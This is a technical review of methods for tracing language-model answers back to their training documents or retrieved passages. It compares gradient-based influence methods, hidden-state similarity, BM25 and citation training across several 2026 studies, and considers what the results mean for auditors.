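Li and colleagues compare their two methods only with text searches, so there are no FakeWiki scores for gradient methods, the other main way of using a model's internals. Other benchmarks test gradient methods on reworded questions, with scores ranging from perfect to barely better than chance. The scores depend heavily on which words the rewording keeps and how a method adds up the evidence within a document.

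### Invented functions and routing rules

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT to find out why tracing methods fail. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on made-up facts, then asked it about them in phrasing that never occurs in the training documents.

In the function task, the model learns that an invented function always returns the same value. The names of the function and the value are new tokens, such as f7 and v7. Another language model wrote the documents in forms such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets, using words like "returns" or "yields" but never "the output of". The test question is "The output of f7(67) is", with an input that no document mentions.

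In the routing task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap, whatever its other properties. The test question is about a valise with a new combination of properties. The word "valise" appears in none of the documents.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In some versions of the function task, they also added one distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that copies the question's format and contains the right answer but concerns a different function. Like a FakeWiki anti-document, it resembles the question and answer without supporting the fact.

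If a fact has N documents, the score is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N. This is stricter than Recall@10 on FakeWiki, where finding one valid source is enough. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 | With distractors, 1 | With distractors, 50 | Routing rules, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
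| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

TRAK compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers by random projection. EK-FAC approximates the influence formula of Koh and Liang, including the Hessian, while Grad-Dot just multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. RepSim compares the final-layer hidden states of the last tokens in the question and the document, without using gradients.

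TRAK's score fell from 0.88 to 0.07 when the number of documents stating each fact rose from one to 50. The drop seems to come largely from the narrow projection. The number of candidates rose from 50 to 2,500, and 4,000 numbers per gradient may be too few to keep that many documents apart. With the wider projection, TRAK still scored 0.51. Repetition may well make tracing harder, but the model also read each document less often. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50.

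Distractors hurt TRAK so badly partly because its formula multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability that the model gave the document's tokens. The models had almost memorised the real documents, so this factor gave them a weight of less than 0.01. The models predicted the distractors less well, so those got a weight of 0.17 to 0.20, roughly 20 to 30 times as much. Without this factor, TRAK's score with distractors rises from 0.01 to 0.85 when each fact has one document, but is still zero when each fact has 50.

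BM25 does well because the reworded questions keep the rare words. The token f7 is in the question and in every document about f7, and the routing questions keep words such as "torn" and "red strap". CATT's questions are therefore closer to FakeWiki's RolePlay and NoiseInjection than to the ferryman's complaint. BM25's success on them supports the expectation that it would also do well on FakeWiki, where Li and colleagues didn't test it, as long as the question still names the bridge. Yu and colleagues kept some synonyms, such as "ripped" for "torn", out of the routing documents, so questions that used those synonyms would be a harder test.

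With 50 documents per rule, the model answered 96% of the test questions correctly, but EK-FAC still found only 12% of the documents. Low scores on the routing task therefore don't just reflect a failure to learn the rules.

### How a document's average hides the fact

A document's gradient is the average of the gradients on its individual tokens. In the bridge article, only a few tokens have anything to do with who designed the bridge, and the rest dilute their contribution. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

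gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln [p / (1 − p)]

p / (1 − p) is the odds of the token, so the right-hand gradient is the gradient of the negative log-odds. SteerFuse leaves out the factor (1 − p). In a model that has learned the bridge article well, this factor is close to zero for "Tolk" after "Maren", so keeping it almost removes the token that states the fact from the gradient.

Suppose "Tolk" contributes 10 to the match between the article and the question, and an ordinary word contributes 1, when both are measured by log-odds. If the model gives "Tolk" a probability of 0.99 and the ordinary word 0.5, their contributions under the usual loss are 0.1 and 0.5, so the ordinary word counts five times as much as the name.

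Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, which removes the factor (1 − p), and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. If the bridge article has 200 tokens, the contribution of 10 from "Tolk" adds only 10/200 = 0.05 to the average over the whole article, which small differences in the other words can easily outweigh. Over its top ten tokens, the article averages (10 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.9, while an article on the weather whose top tokens all contribute 1 averages 1.0.

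Grad-Dot is the clearest example. On the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact, it scored 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised the score to 0.30, and changing only the loss raised it to 0.35. With both changes, it scored 1.00. The next table averages over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | Functions: before → after | With distractors: before → after | Routing rules: before → after |
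|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

The near-perfect scores may make the repaired methods look better at tracing than they are. In the function task, each value belongs to one function, and a typical document repeats it several times, while a distractor contains it only once. A method could therefore find every source by looking for documents in which v7 occurs often, without connecting v7 to f7. The log-odds scores concentrate on these value tokens. Without distractors, the value appears among a document's top ten tokens 5 to 11 times as often as chance would predict. This shortcut isn't available in the routing task, where every document mentions both Cedar and Birch. The best repaired method reaches 0.55 on that task, against 1.00 for BM25.

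Distractors also cause trouble partly because they are short. They have about 12 tokens, while the real documents have about 240, so averaging dilutes a relevant token much less in a distractor. With log-odds and no token selection, Grad-Dot scored 0.05 when it averaged over each document's tokens and 0.85 when it summed over them. The same bias could matter on FakeWiki, because deleting facts from an article makes the anti-document shorter than the original.

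An auditor using the repairs would have to decide how many tokens to keep, and the best number was larger for routing rules than for functions. Without known sources to test against, the auditor would have no obvious way to choose.

Averaged hidden states have the same weakness, and a similar fix would be easy to try on FakeWiki. It would score each document by the few tokens whose hidden states best match the answer.

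### When the model writes its own answer

Yu and colleagues supply the correct answer for CATT's gradient methods to trace, but an auditor has to trace whatever the model wrote. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) shows how much difference this can make.

The experiments used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 988 of the prompts and answers it had trained on. In one test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased both the prompt and the answer. For example, "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?" The method then compared the gradient on the paraphrase with the gradients on five training examples that BM25 had selected, one of which was always the original. It picked the original 99.3% of the time.

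In the other test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased only the prompt, and the model wrote a new answer to it. The method picked the original 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A likely reason is the length of the answers. In the original examples, the median prompt has 21 tokens and the median answer has 369, so the answer probably contributes most of the gradient. A paraphrased answer still makes the same points in the same order, but an answer the model writes itself may make entirely different points.

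The original example may also not be the source of the model's answer. The model could have learned whether brain cells move from the 1.3 trillion tokens of its initial training, and the 988 examples were a subset of just one of four datasets used for its later training. If the original example had little effect on the new answer, even a perfect influence method wouldn't rank it first. Unlike FakeWiki's questions about invented bridges, these prompts have no single document that the answer must have come from. The result is therefore weak evidence that gradient-based methods fail to find a source, but it does show that success on paraphrased training examples doesn't carry over to text the model writes itself.

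Using only some of the model's components helped a little. Hinterleitner and colleagues added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved accuracy, and reached about 36%. They seem to have chosen the components using the same examples they used for scoring, so accuracy would probably be lower on new examples.

FakeWiki's answers are short and factual, so gradient methods should trace them more easily than several paragraphs about brain cells, provided the model answers correctly.

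### Why last-token states did so badly

RepSim averaged 0.10 on CATT's function task, 0.00 with distractors and 0.14 on routing rules. Yu and colleagues conclude that final representations alone lack a useful signal for attribution. That seems too strong, because RepSim did better on routing rules than most of the unrepaired gradient methods. It ranked a random source above a random other document 68% of the time, compared with at most 55% for any of them. RepSim carried some information about the source, but rarely enough to put the right documents at the top.

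Its failure with distractors was complete, however. It ranked practically every distractor above the real documents for the same question.

Hidden states have produced much better results in other work. In the invented-entity test by Akyürek and colleagues, hidden-state similarity was almost perfect, though on a small preselected pool. Li and colleagues' trained ranker does far better than chance on FakeWiki, and at least some of its results appear to depend on hidden states. RepSim differs from these methods in several ways, and no published experiment tests those differences one at a time.

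The choice of token is probably a large part of the problem. A document's last token is often a full stop or a closing bracket, and the model uses that token's final-layer state to predict what comes next. The question ends in "is", where the model is about to produce v7, so there is little reason to expect the two states to be similar, even if both texts are about f7. A distractor is a single line in the question's format, so its last state may well be closer to the question's. Averaging over all tokens, as Li and colleagues do, makes the comparison depend less on how each text ends.

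Using a middle layer might help RepSim too. But the FakeWiki ranker, like RepSim, seems to use the final layer, so the choice of layer can't easily explain why the ranker succeeds where RepSim fails.

The ranker's score is much more useful than SteerFuse's untrained one, so training the comparison probably matters more, although the two methods also represent the answer differently.

The tasks are also very different. All the documents in CATT's function task are about functions that return a constant, and one function's documents differ from another's mainly in a name and a value. FakeWiki's articles cover varied subjects, such as bridges, people and organisations, so a method that only recognises the topic can do well. The same averaged hidden states might make the bridge article easy to find and still be almost useless for telling f7 from f8. FakeWiki's closest equivalent to distinguishing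 two functions is choosing between an article and its anti-document, which Recall@10 barely tests.

I think the choice of token and the difference in tasks explain most of the gap, but testing this would take little compute. RepSim processed 5,000 documents in about seven minutes, compared with 39 hours for the run that included EK-FAC and Grad-Dot. Yu and colleagues have released their documents and trained models. Someone could rerun RepSim with averaged states at every layer, then train a small network like Li and colleagues' on half of the functions and test it on the other half.

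### Removing the documents and training again

All the scores so far measure whether a method finds documents that state the fact. To measure influence directly, researchers can remove the documents a method ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether it still gives the answer.

Yu and colleagues did this with the real Wikipedia facts that Akyürek and colleagues had collected. They trained a model of 300 million parameters on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, the same number as were labelled as stating one of the 50 facts, and retrained the model. Models retrained with nothing removed got 86% of the facts right on average.

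| Examples removed | Share of labelled sources removed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled sources | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Grad-Dot, original | 8% | 7 |
| Grad-Dot, both repairs | 18% | 23 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, both repairs | 28% | 46 |

Removing the examples chosen by the repaired EK-FAC lowered accuracy by 46 points, compared with 9 points for removing every labelled source, even though the chosen examples included only 28% of the labelled sources. The log-odds repair therefore helps with real facts too, and on a measure where a method can't score well just by finding the answer's words. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference in this test.

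Some of the influential examples taught the model how to answer a type of question. Removing the examples chosen with log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by about 8 to 15 points, but hardly affected facts of other kinds. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was still about three times as large, so the methods found more than just examples that taught general patterns. The model may also have learned some of the facts from examples that nobody had labelled.

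The best method therefore depends on the auditor's goal. For finding a passage that states the answer, BM25 is the better choice on these data, because its selection contains 76% of the labelled sources. An auditor who wants the model to stop giving the answer would do better with EK-FAC, although many of the documents it returns wouldn't look like sources to a human reader.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that starts from the model's answer. DABGO makes two copies of the model, then trains one for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It then measures how well each copy predicts every training passage. If the two copies differ a great deal on the bridge article, DABGO treats the article as influential for the answer.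 The method relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly mutual, so that if training on the article affects how well the model predicts the answer, training on the answer also affects how well it predicts the article.

To check their rankings, Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small model on literary texts without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the original output more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding search. But the test covered only four outputs and concerned literary style more than facts.

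For facts, they used Chang and colleagues' test, which needs less compute and takes one extra training step, but they counted changes in the output's probability in either direction. BM25 produced a larger average change than DABGO when the test used only the top passage (159% against 134%), but DABGO led with three or more passages. The prompts were also plain, consisting only of the subject's name, such as "Paris". Neither retraining experiment disguises a question, so it is unclear whether these methods would find the same influential documents for the ferryman's complaint as for the plain question.

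Influence scores can also be fairly coarse. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) used TrackStar to trace questions such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?" to 72 sections of Wikipedia articles. Half of the sections were about animal welfare, and the other half came from the same articles but covered other subjects. Animal-welfare sections made up 68% of the top five results, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is statistically clear, but a keyword search for "animal welfare" might do better. The result also shows only a preference for the right topic, because a section about any other company's policy counts as a success.

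### Models trained to name their sources

Another approach is to train the model to cite its sources, so that nobody has to trace them afterwards. The simplest version adds each document's title to the end of its text before training. After training on the bridge article in this form, the model might answer "Maren Tolk" and add "Ostrel Bridge" as its source.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works for memorised quotations but rarely for facts that the model has to paraphrase or combine from different parts of a document. Putting the title closer to each fact, for example after every sentence, helped only slightly. The model seems to learn which title follows a given text without connecting the title to the facts in it.

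Active Indexing, an alternative to simply adding titles, adds two kinds of synthetic training text. One kind starts from the title and asks for a fact, as in "According to Ostrel Bridge, who designed the crossing?" The other poses a question, then gives the answer and its source, often drawing on several related documents. Both kinds restate the facts in many different ways. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Active Indexing improved citation precision by up to 30.2% over simply adding titles. The results were still improving when the synthetic text was 16 times as long as the original documents.

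Many of the test questions call for paraphrase or synthesis, so the gains are good evidence that the training makes citations less dependent on exact wording. But an ordinary question in new words is much easier than a scrambled question or a riddle. If the model works out that the ferryman means the Ostrel Bridge, it may be able to cite the article by name, which would give the auditor the word the question hides. If it doesn't, it may still cite a document that has nothing to do with the answer, and the citation would look valid because Huang and colleagues restrict citations to titles in the corpus.

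Titles also can't distinguish an article from an anti-document with the same name. To use the method on FakeWiki, someone would have to give every version of the bridge article its own title and teach the model which facts belong to which version. Developers have to build this kind of citation into training, so an auditor can't use it on a finished model that was trained without it.

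## Telling memory from a document in the prompt

In the tests so far, the target model answered from training alone. Many deployed systems search a document collection for each question and put the results in the prompt, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation. If the prompt contains the article on the Ostrel Bridge and the model answers "Maren Tolk", the name may have come from the prompt or from training on the same article. An auditor needs to know which, because searching the training corpus makes little sense if the name came from the prompt.

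Finding copied text is the easier part. Phukan and colleagues reported in 2024 that hidden states can be used to locate the spans of a prompt that a model copied into its answer. But if the model has also learned the article, a match in the prompt shows only that it could have read the name there. Four studies from 2026 looked for stronger evidence, and at first sight they disagree about whether a model's internal states contain it.

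### When only one source is available

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built AttriWiki, a dataset in which each answer has only one possible source. They took names from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to test whether the target model could supply each name without the passage. If it succeeded even once, they deleted every mention of the name from the passage, so the model had to supply it from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in and deleted a different one, so the model had to take it from the passage. Each passage then ended with a cue such as "The designer of the bridge is called".

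The probes predict the source from the hidden states at one token. The scores are macro-F1, which is close to accuracy here. The last column gives the better score from two classifiers that used only the passage's text.

| Model | Final layer, first token of the answer | Mix of layers, first token | Mix of layers, last token of the name | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
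| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.680 |

The mixed-layer probes relied mostly on the upper-middle layers, which is more evidence that the final layer is a poor choice.

These scores are less useful to an auditor than they look. By construction, the passage contains the name when the model had to read it and omits the name when the model had to remember it. An auditor could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly by searching the passage for the name in the answer, without any hidden states. (The text-only classifiers couldn't do this because they didn't have the answer.) A probe is useful only if it also works when the name is in the prompt but the model answered from memory.

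Brink and colleagues ran three further tests with SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages:

- When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory.
- When the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, 87.1% of the answers counted as coming from the passage.
- When the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context, the linear probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541.

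A probe that only detected whether the name had appeared in the prompt would produce the first two results but should fail the third test, as the complex probe nearly did. The linear probe therefore seems to detect more than repetition, but it still errs fairly often when the prompt contains an unrelated mention of the answer.

Brink and colleagues take the 87.1% to mean that models tend to use the passage when they could also answer from memory. But the figure appears to come from the probe's own classifications, with no independent evidence of where those answers came from. It does show that the probe isn't just detecting whether the model has stored the fact, since the model had stored all the facts tested here.

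### When the label records training data

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's hidden states with and without a passage in the prompt. At each of 10 to 23 layers, they subtracted one state from the other and measured how far the difference extends along the direction in which such differences vary most. A classifier used these measurements to predict whether the passage had probably been in the model's training data. The passages came from Wikipedia. Those likely to have been in the training data dated from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018.

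Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that used only the probability the model gave the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. On a second dataset, of book extracts, the AUC for three of the models was between 0.84 and 0.97.

An auditor could not determine where an answer came from even with a perfect score. A model trained on the bridge article can still read "Tolk" in the prompt, and the correct label would be "in the training data" whether the model read the name there or remembered it. Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to identify the source of any single answer.

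It is also unclear whether the classifier detects training at all. On a third dataset, MIMIR, its AUC fell to between 0.485 and 0.552. The paper's explanation is that the training documents in MIMIR came from a collection called the Pile and the others from Wikipedia and patents, and that this difference in origin hid the signal. That explanation is strange, because a difference in origin should make the two groups easier to separate.

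The classifier may partly detect the age of the Wikipedia passages, since texts from before 2017 and after 2018 cover different events. A control that matched passages by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06, but it didn't match them by date. The MIMIR labels may also be wrong for these models, because membership in all the datasets makes exposure likely but doesn't confirm it.

Part of the signal can also be detected without comparing prompts. A classifier given only the model's final hidden state for the passage reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.83, and for both versions of Llama it beat the main method.

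The published scores are also inconsistent. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.778 in the main results and 0.957 in later comparisons on what seems to be the same task. Some of those comparisons use more layers, but one lists 11, about as many as the 12 in the main results.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

An auditor could ask the model whether it used the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what the model's answer to that question depends on, using 155 simple facts and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt contained one sentence, which might be true ("The capital of France is Paris"), false ("The capital of France is Tokyo"), about something else, or without any facts. After the model had answered, they asked it whether its source was "context" or "knowledge".

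They then edited the model's *cache*, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. The model uses these numbers when it processes later tokens. The numbers stored for the same question can differ depending on the document before it. Editing the cache after the answer but before the source question changes the information available to the model without changing the words of the answer.

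| Edit to the cache | Reports that changed, in each of the four models |
|---|---|
| Remove the false document, or replace it with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the model's answer | 0% |
| Replace the question and answer entries with those from a run that gave the same answer but reported the other source | 100% |
| Replace them with entries from a run of the same kind | 0% |

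To produce the report, the models therefore relied on numbers stored while they processed the question and wrote the answer. They didn't check the document again. The results were nearly as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2–100% of reports followed the transplanted entries.

For the two smaller models, the team also computed the average difference between the stored values when the prompt contained a true document and when it contained an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting three times this difference reversed 98.9–100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

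The same directions also affected the answers. When the team applied them at twice the average difference while the models were answering, 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's switched from the document's version to the remembered one. When the team reversed the change, 85% and 73% switched from the remembered version to the document's. Random changes switched at most 4.1% of answers, except that they switched 24% of OLMo-3-7B's answers to the document's version. So the stored state is connected to the choice of source and isn't just a label attached afterwards.

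None of this shows that the reports are accurate. The team kept only runs with the expected answer and report. When the document gave Paris as the capital of France, the expected report was "context", but the models could answer "Paris" without the document, and nothing established which source they had used. The report may only reflect whether a document supporting the answer was available when the model wrote the report.

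Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities but did not settle the question. They kept the false document in place and changed the instructions so that the model answered from the document in one run and from memory in the other. The difference between those runs also gave a direction that could reverse reports. However, the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other, so the direction may partly encode the answer itself.

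### Why a supporting document can hide the difference

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly which source a model used. They gave it a question with five retrieved passages and located a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced the number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They attributed the answer to the passages if the model gave the new number, and to memory if it repeated the original.

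By this test, 1.2% of answers came from memory for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models still cited a passage in 89–100% of their answers from memory, so a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

The test is easy to get wrong. An earlier version left the passage titles unedited, so a model could still read the original year there, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B came out at 18.7% instead of 8.2%. The labels also depend on how believable the new number is. A model might take a date from the passage the first time but reject an absurd replacement the second time, and the test would wrongly label its answer as coming from memory.

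Abbas and colleagues then tried to predict these labels without editing the passages. The table gives the AUC for signals measured at the number itself. It leaves out the smallest model, which had only six answers from memory.

| Signal | AUC across five models |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the number without the passages | 0.67–0.81 |
| Change in log-probability when the passages are added | 0.70–0.82 |
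| Log-probability of the number with the passages | 0.46–0.58 |

When the passages were present, the number's probability did not reliably indicate its source. Neither did entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

They explain this by pointing out that a model is already confident about a fact it has memorised, so a supporting passage changes little. A fact the model doesn't know becomes just as probable once the passage supplies it. Suppose the article in the prompt says that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1794, and the auditor later changes the date to 1797. The probabilities are invented:

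| What the model does | Probability of "1794" without the article | With the article | Change in log-probability | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date and relies on memory | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1794 |
| Doesn't know the date and reads it | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 1797 |
| Knows the date but follows the article | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1797 |

With the article present, the probability is 0.98 in every row, partly because the model always writes the most probable token in these experiments, so any number it writes is likely to have a high probability. Removing the article distinguishes the middle row from the other two, which remain identical until the auditor edits the date.

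Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without the passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the edited passages anyway. Within this group, the best signal had an AUC of only 0.651, compared with 0.812 when the model couldn't produce the number from memory. The signal therefore mostly measures whether the model can recall the number, rather than which source it used for its answer.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to use. At its best, only 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. An auditor also wouldn't know in advance which number to test, and checking every number in the answer lowered the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668.

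Other methods did no better. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, perhaps because the remaining passages or the model's memory could still supply the number. A program that checks whether a passage supports the answer performed at chance. In a check of Qwen2.5-7B's cited passages, the edit had removed the remembered number from all 35 passages cited for answers from memory, yet the program failed to detect the mismatch. Its poor performance therefore can't be due only to models citing passages that agree with their answers, which is the explanation Abbas and colleagues give.

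### Do the results conflict?

Differences between models don't explain the disagreement, because three of the studies used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The studies differ much more in what they tried to predict and what they measured:

| Study | What the label records | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Brink and colleagues | The only source that could supply the answer | Hidden states with the passage present |
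| Yu, Xing and colleagues | Whether the passage was probably in the training data | Change in hidden states when the passage is added |
| Afendulev and colleagues | The source the model reports | Stored keys and values |
| Abbas and colleagues | Whether the answer survives an edit to the passages | Output probabilities with and without the passages |

The sharpest disagreement seems to be between Brink and colleagues, whose probes work with the passage present, and Abbas and colleagues, who argue that a detector reading the model's state at that point measures the wrong thing. But Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities, and acknowledge that hidden states could contain information those probabilities lack. The cache experiments make this plausible, since two runs that both answered "Paris" left different stored states, which led to different reports.

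The probes also had an easier task, which was to separate a passage that supplied the answer from one that didn't. Most of the cache experiments used a similar contrast. Abbas and colleagues always had passages that supplied the answer and wanted to know whether the model had relied on them. Hidden states could be a very good guide to whether a passage supplies the answer but useless for telling whether the model relied on it, so the two sets of results are compatible.

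The case that matters most to an auditor is therefore still untested. In that case, the model learned in training that Tolk designed the bridge, the article in the prompt also contains this fact, and the auditor wants to know which source produced the answer. Brink and colleagues have hidden states for such cases but no independent labels, and Abbas and colleagues have only the labels. Running a probe on the cases where the model had already learned the number would combine the two, but it would take more data, because Qwen2.5-7B has only 29 answers from memory in that group.

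### Irrelevant or misleading documents

Irrelevant documents that don't contain the answer seem to do little damage to these signals. The probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory, and models in the cache experiments usually reported "knowledge". But such documents can change the answer. With an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, only 81–82% of OLMo-3-7B's runs gave both the expected answer and the expected report, mainly because the model refused to answer in many of the others.

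An irrelevant passage that happens to contain the right answer is more harmful, lowering the probe's score to 0.724. Retrieval systems may well return such passages because they choose texts that share words with the question.

Brink and colleagues also found that errors rose by up to about 70% when the model appeared to rely on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it appeared to rely on memory instead of a relevant passage. They used the probe to classify which source the model had relied on, so the probe's mistakes affect these figures.

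Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to keep the original year when a misleading document changed it by a larger amount. When Abbas and colleagues moved the year by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of the model's answers kept the original, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. At the default setting of 18 to 40 years, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records gave the false date but included an objection that the source looked wrong. The study counts those answers as coming from the passages.

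The model answered from memory 9.1% of the time with one passage and 7.7% with ten, a difference well within chance. That experiment didn't measure whether extra passages made the model's reliance on memory harder to detect. Yu, Xing and colleagues also didn't test irrelevant or misleading passages.

### Reworded prompts

Of the studies, *The Attribution Blind Spot* came closest to testing reworded prompts. Yu, Xing and colleagues tried four templates for presenting the passage and the request, and the standard deviation of the AUC across templates was below 0.02 in each of three models. They also asked for summaries and answers to a general question about the passage, and the AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across six models. These tests changed the instructions around the passage but didn't disguise what the user wanted to know.

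Abbas and colleagues varied only the number of worked examples in the prompt. The share of answers from memory rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. Brink and colleagues didn't test their probe on reworded versions of the same question, and Afendulev and colleagues used only one wording for the question about the source. None of the four studies used a persona, scrambled the question, turned it into a riddle, or added filler to it as FakeWiki does.

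Comparing answers with and without the document could easily be misleading when the question is disguised. Suppose the model knows who designed the Ostrel Bridge but can't work out which bridge the ferryman means. Without the article, it gives "Tolk" a probability of 0.05. With the article in the prompt, it recognises the bridge and the probability rises to 0.98. The model may have used the article only to identify the bridge and recalled the name from memory, even though the large increase suggests that it read the name in the article.
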